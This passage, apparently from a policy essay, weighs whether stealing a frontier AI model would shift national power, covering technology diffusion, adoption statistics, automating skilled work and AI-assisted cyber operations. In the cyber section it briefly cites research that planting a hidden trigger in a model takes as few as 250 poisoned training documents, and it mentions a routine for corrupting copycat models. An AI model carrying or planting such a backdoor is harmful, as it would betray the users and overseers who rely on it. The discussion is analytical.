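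A stolen model would remove only part of the delay, however, because output also depends on power stations, chip factories and machines, which the follower would still have to build. Davidson's scenario is therefore less of an exception to diffusion theory than it first appears. AI would still have to spread through most of the leader's economy, though it might do so within years, with machines doing much of the work. China's factories and electricity could then be a greater advantage than they are now. Other countries could share in some of the leader's growth through trade and the spread of technology, which Davidson also analyses.

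Nothing like this has happened yet, and Moll and Imas expect growth to stay far below such rates. The early signs of acceleration come from AI research, which is a very small part of the economy.

A less extreme version is easier to imagine. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that countries outside the two AI powers should base their choices on the speed of progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has a strong incentive to restrict access to its best models. It did so briefly in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

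Theft would be most valuable under the same conditions, because a country that could neither buy access nor download something nearly as good would have more to gain from stealing a model. But in that scenario the leading developers have also learned to stop distillation and protect their methods, so the model would be harder to steal. Large amounts of computing power also drive the fast progress, and the thief would have fewer of the chips it needed to keep up.

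Automating research could make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would know them and spies would have fewer people to recruit. It could also make them easier to steal, because AI agents need written records of what experienced staff know. It is not clear which effect will be larger.

### If AI supplied the missing skills

Ding gives skilled people a central role because somebody has to adapt a general-purpose technology to each industry's needs. AI may be able to do part of that work itself and so drive its own spread. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen raise this possibility in a single sentence, and Ding does not address it in the reply.

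The effect could be large. Suppose two countries each have a million firms, and adapting AI to one firm takes an engineer a year. The leader has 200,000 suitable engineers, and the country that stole the model has 20,000. The table shows how long each country would take to adapt AI to all its firms if AI did part of the work.

| Share of the work done by AI | Leader | Thief | Thief's extra delay |
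|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 50 years | 45 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 25 years | 22.5 years |
| 90% | 6 months | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 18 days | 6 months | about 5 months |

AI helps both countries equally, so the thief always takes ten times as long as the leader. But AI could shorten the thief's delay from 45 years, which could decide which country leads, to five months, which probably could not. AI would have to replace nearly all engineers to undermine Ding's argument. If it did only half the work, the thief would still need a generation.

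The example covers only engineering. A manager also has to decide to reorganise a firm, employees have to go along, and a regulator may have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise these obstacles in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption still takes decades, as it did with electricity. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because users need proof that a system is reliable.

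The evidence on adoption so far partly supports each side. By Microsoft's estimate, 31% of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. By comparison, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery 16 years after manufacturers first used them. This comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because people can open a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own. The census survey that found 18% of American firms using AI in a business function comes closer to measuring the kind of adoption that raises productivity, but it does not show whether firms have reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction can therefore explain why AI seems to be everywhere yet has had only a small effect on national output.

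New companies might get around some of the obstacles. A firm that uses AI for most of its work from the start has no old routines to change, and it can take customers from established firms. Electrification spread partly in this way, since the best time to adopt the new layout was when a firm was building a new factory. But this would require a government that lets established firms fail, and some of the governments most likely to steal a model are reluctant to do that.

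Researchers can more easily test whether AI can do skilled work unaided. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task that an Epoch AI researcher gave it. The improvement therefore seems to have been rapid, although the tasks differed.

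A score of 65% does not mean that a company could dismiss 65% of its staff, because someone has to find and fix the problems in each piece of work, and that takes much of the skill needed to do the work. A country with few experts would be the least able to do this. At its present level, AI probably helps most where skilled people are already plentiful, as Daniotti found among programmers.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it did, diffusion theory's emphasis on training ordinary engineers could become outdated within a few years. Countries would then differ in how much computing power they had to run AI workers and how freely firms could use them.

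Even so, theft would have made the difference only if the stolen model was good enough to replace skilled staff and the thief's own models and the best open-weight models were not. Without the theft, a rival nine months behind would reach the same point nine months later. China would also be using chips, which it is short of, to replace engineers, whom it has in abundance. A small, rich country with large data centres and few engineers would gain more from doing this, but it would be less likely to become a world leader.

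### Cyber operations need few users

An intelligence agency can use a model for cyber operations without reorganising factories, and it needs far fewer chips than a national economy does. Cyber operations are therefore the easiest way for a state to gain some kind of power from a stolen model, and one of the main reasons it might steal one.

In his April testimony, Lohn said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, when the best models began to offer a tactical advantage, especially in finding flaws in software. In 2025, an AI system from the company XBow found more flaws than any human competitor on a public ranking. Because China could not try Anthropic's Mythos, it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities.

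Lohn points out that, besides model weights, AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly discovered security flaws, many of them unrepaired. A thief could use such a list immediately, even without any chips. Many of the companies are also young and have little experience defending themselves against foreign intelligence services.

China also has reasons to hesitate before using a stolen model. It has long worried that foreign AI could carry its makers' views or respond to hidden triggers. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 training documents were enough to plant such a trigger, and says that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for corrupting models meant to copy the company's product. An agency with stolen weights would struggle to prove that they contained nothing similar. That uncertainty matters more for secret operations than for office work, because an unreliable model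 could ruin an operation.

How much the thief gains depends partly on timing, because the victim can use the same model to find and repair flaws in its own software. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in important software and defenders can repair 150 a month. Defenders who have the model to themselves for six months can repair 900 flaws before a rival has an equally good model, but if a thief copies it the day it is finished, all 1,000 are still unrepaired.

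A six-month head start is realistic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model does about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A theft would mainly take away that head start, so a thief who got the model half a year after its completion would gain much less.

Repairs may be slower than in the example. AI can write them, but Lohn says the hard part is installing them, because some systems cannot easily stop for an update and updates sometimes crash computers. The volunteers and companies that maintain software already receive more reports than they can handle. But most major intrusions have exploited simple lapses, such as default passwords, which AI could help organisations find and correct. Lohn considers it unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

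In April 2026, attackers were still mostly experimenting with AI. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty Anthropic models in a series of real attacks. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Lohn called the risk of a large increase in China's ability to break into foreign systems "more hypothetical than realized".

Attackers may also not need to steal weights if cheap open models are good enough for ordinary attacks. A stolen frontier model would presumably help more against well-defended targets, but there is little public evidence on how much more.

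### From one component to aggregate power

Better hacking improves one component of national power, but it could affect the aggregate by damaging a rival's economy. If attacks reduced the leader's GDP by 1% for a year, its score on Beckley's index would fall by about 2%, ten times as much as the theft added to the thief's own score in the worked example. But the leader's output would recover once it repaired its systems, and the thief's firms would be no more productive than before. The leader would probably also retaliate. A temporary loss of this size would matter for the balance of power mainly at the start of a war, when a few weeks of disruption might affect the outcome.

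Spying could have a more lasting effect. Earlier thieves often collected more information than they could use. A capable model could search stolen files, translate them and explain them to the engineers who need them. An intelligence agency could use the model this way even if AI were not widely used in the economy.

A stolen model might also help the thief steal the next one. This would weaken much of the case against worrying about a single theft, which is that the copy soon goes out of date. If each copy made the next theft easier, the thief could stay close to the frontier for years, much as East Germany's spies supplied its industries for two decades. However, the developer would usually have a newer model to defend itself with, and if it discovered the theft, it would know what the stolen model could do.

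Cyber capability could overturn the diffusion view only if it decided a war or gave the thief a steady supply of technology that made its whole economy more productive. As far as is publicly known, stealing an AI model has not yet led to either. The second would still require firms that could use the stolen technology.
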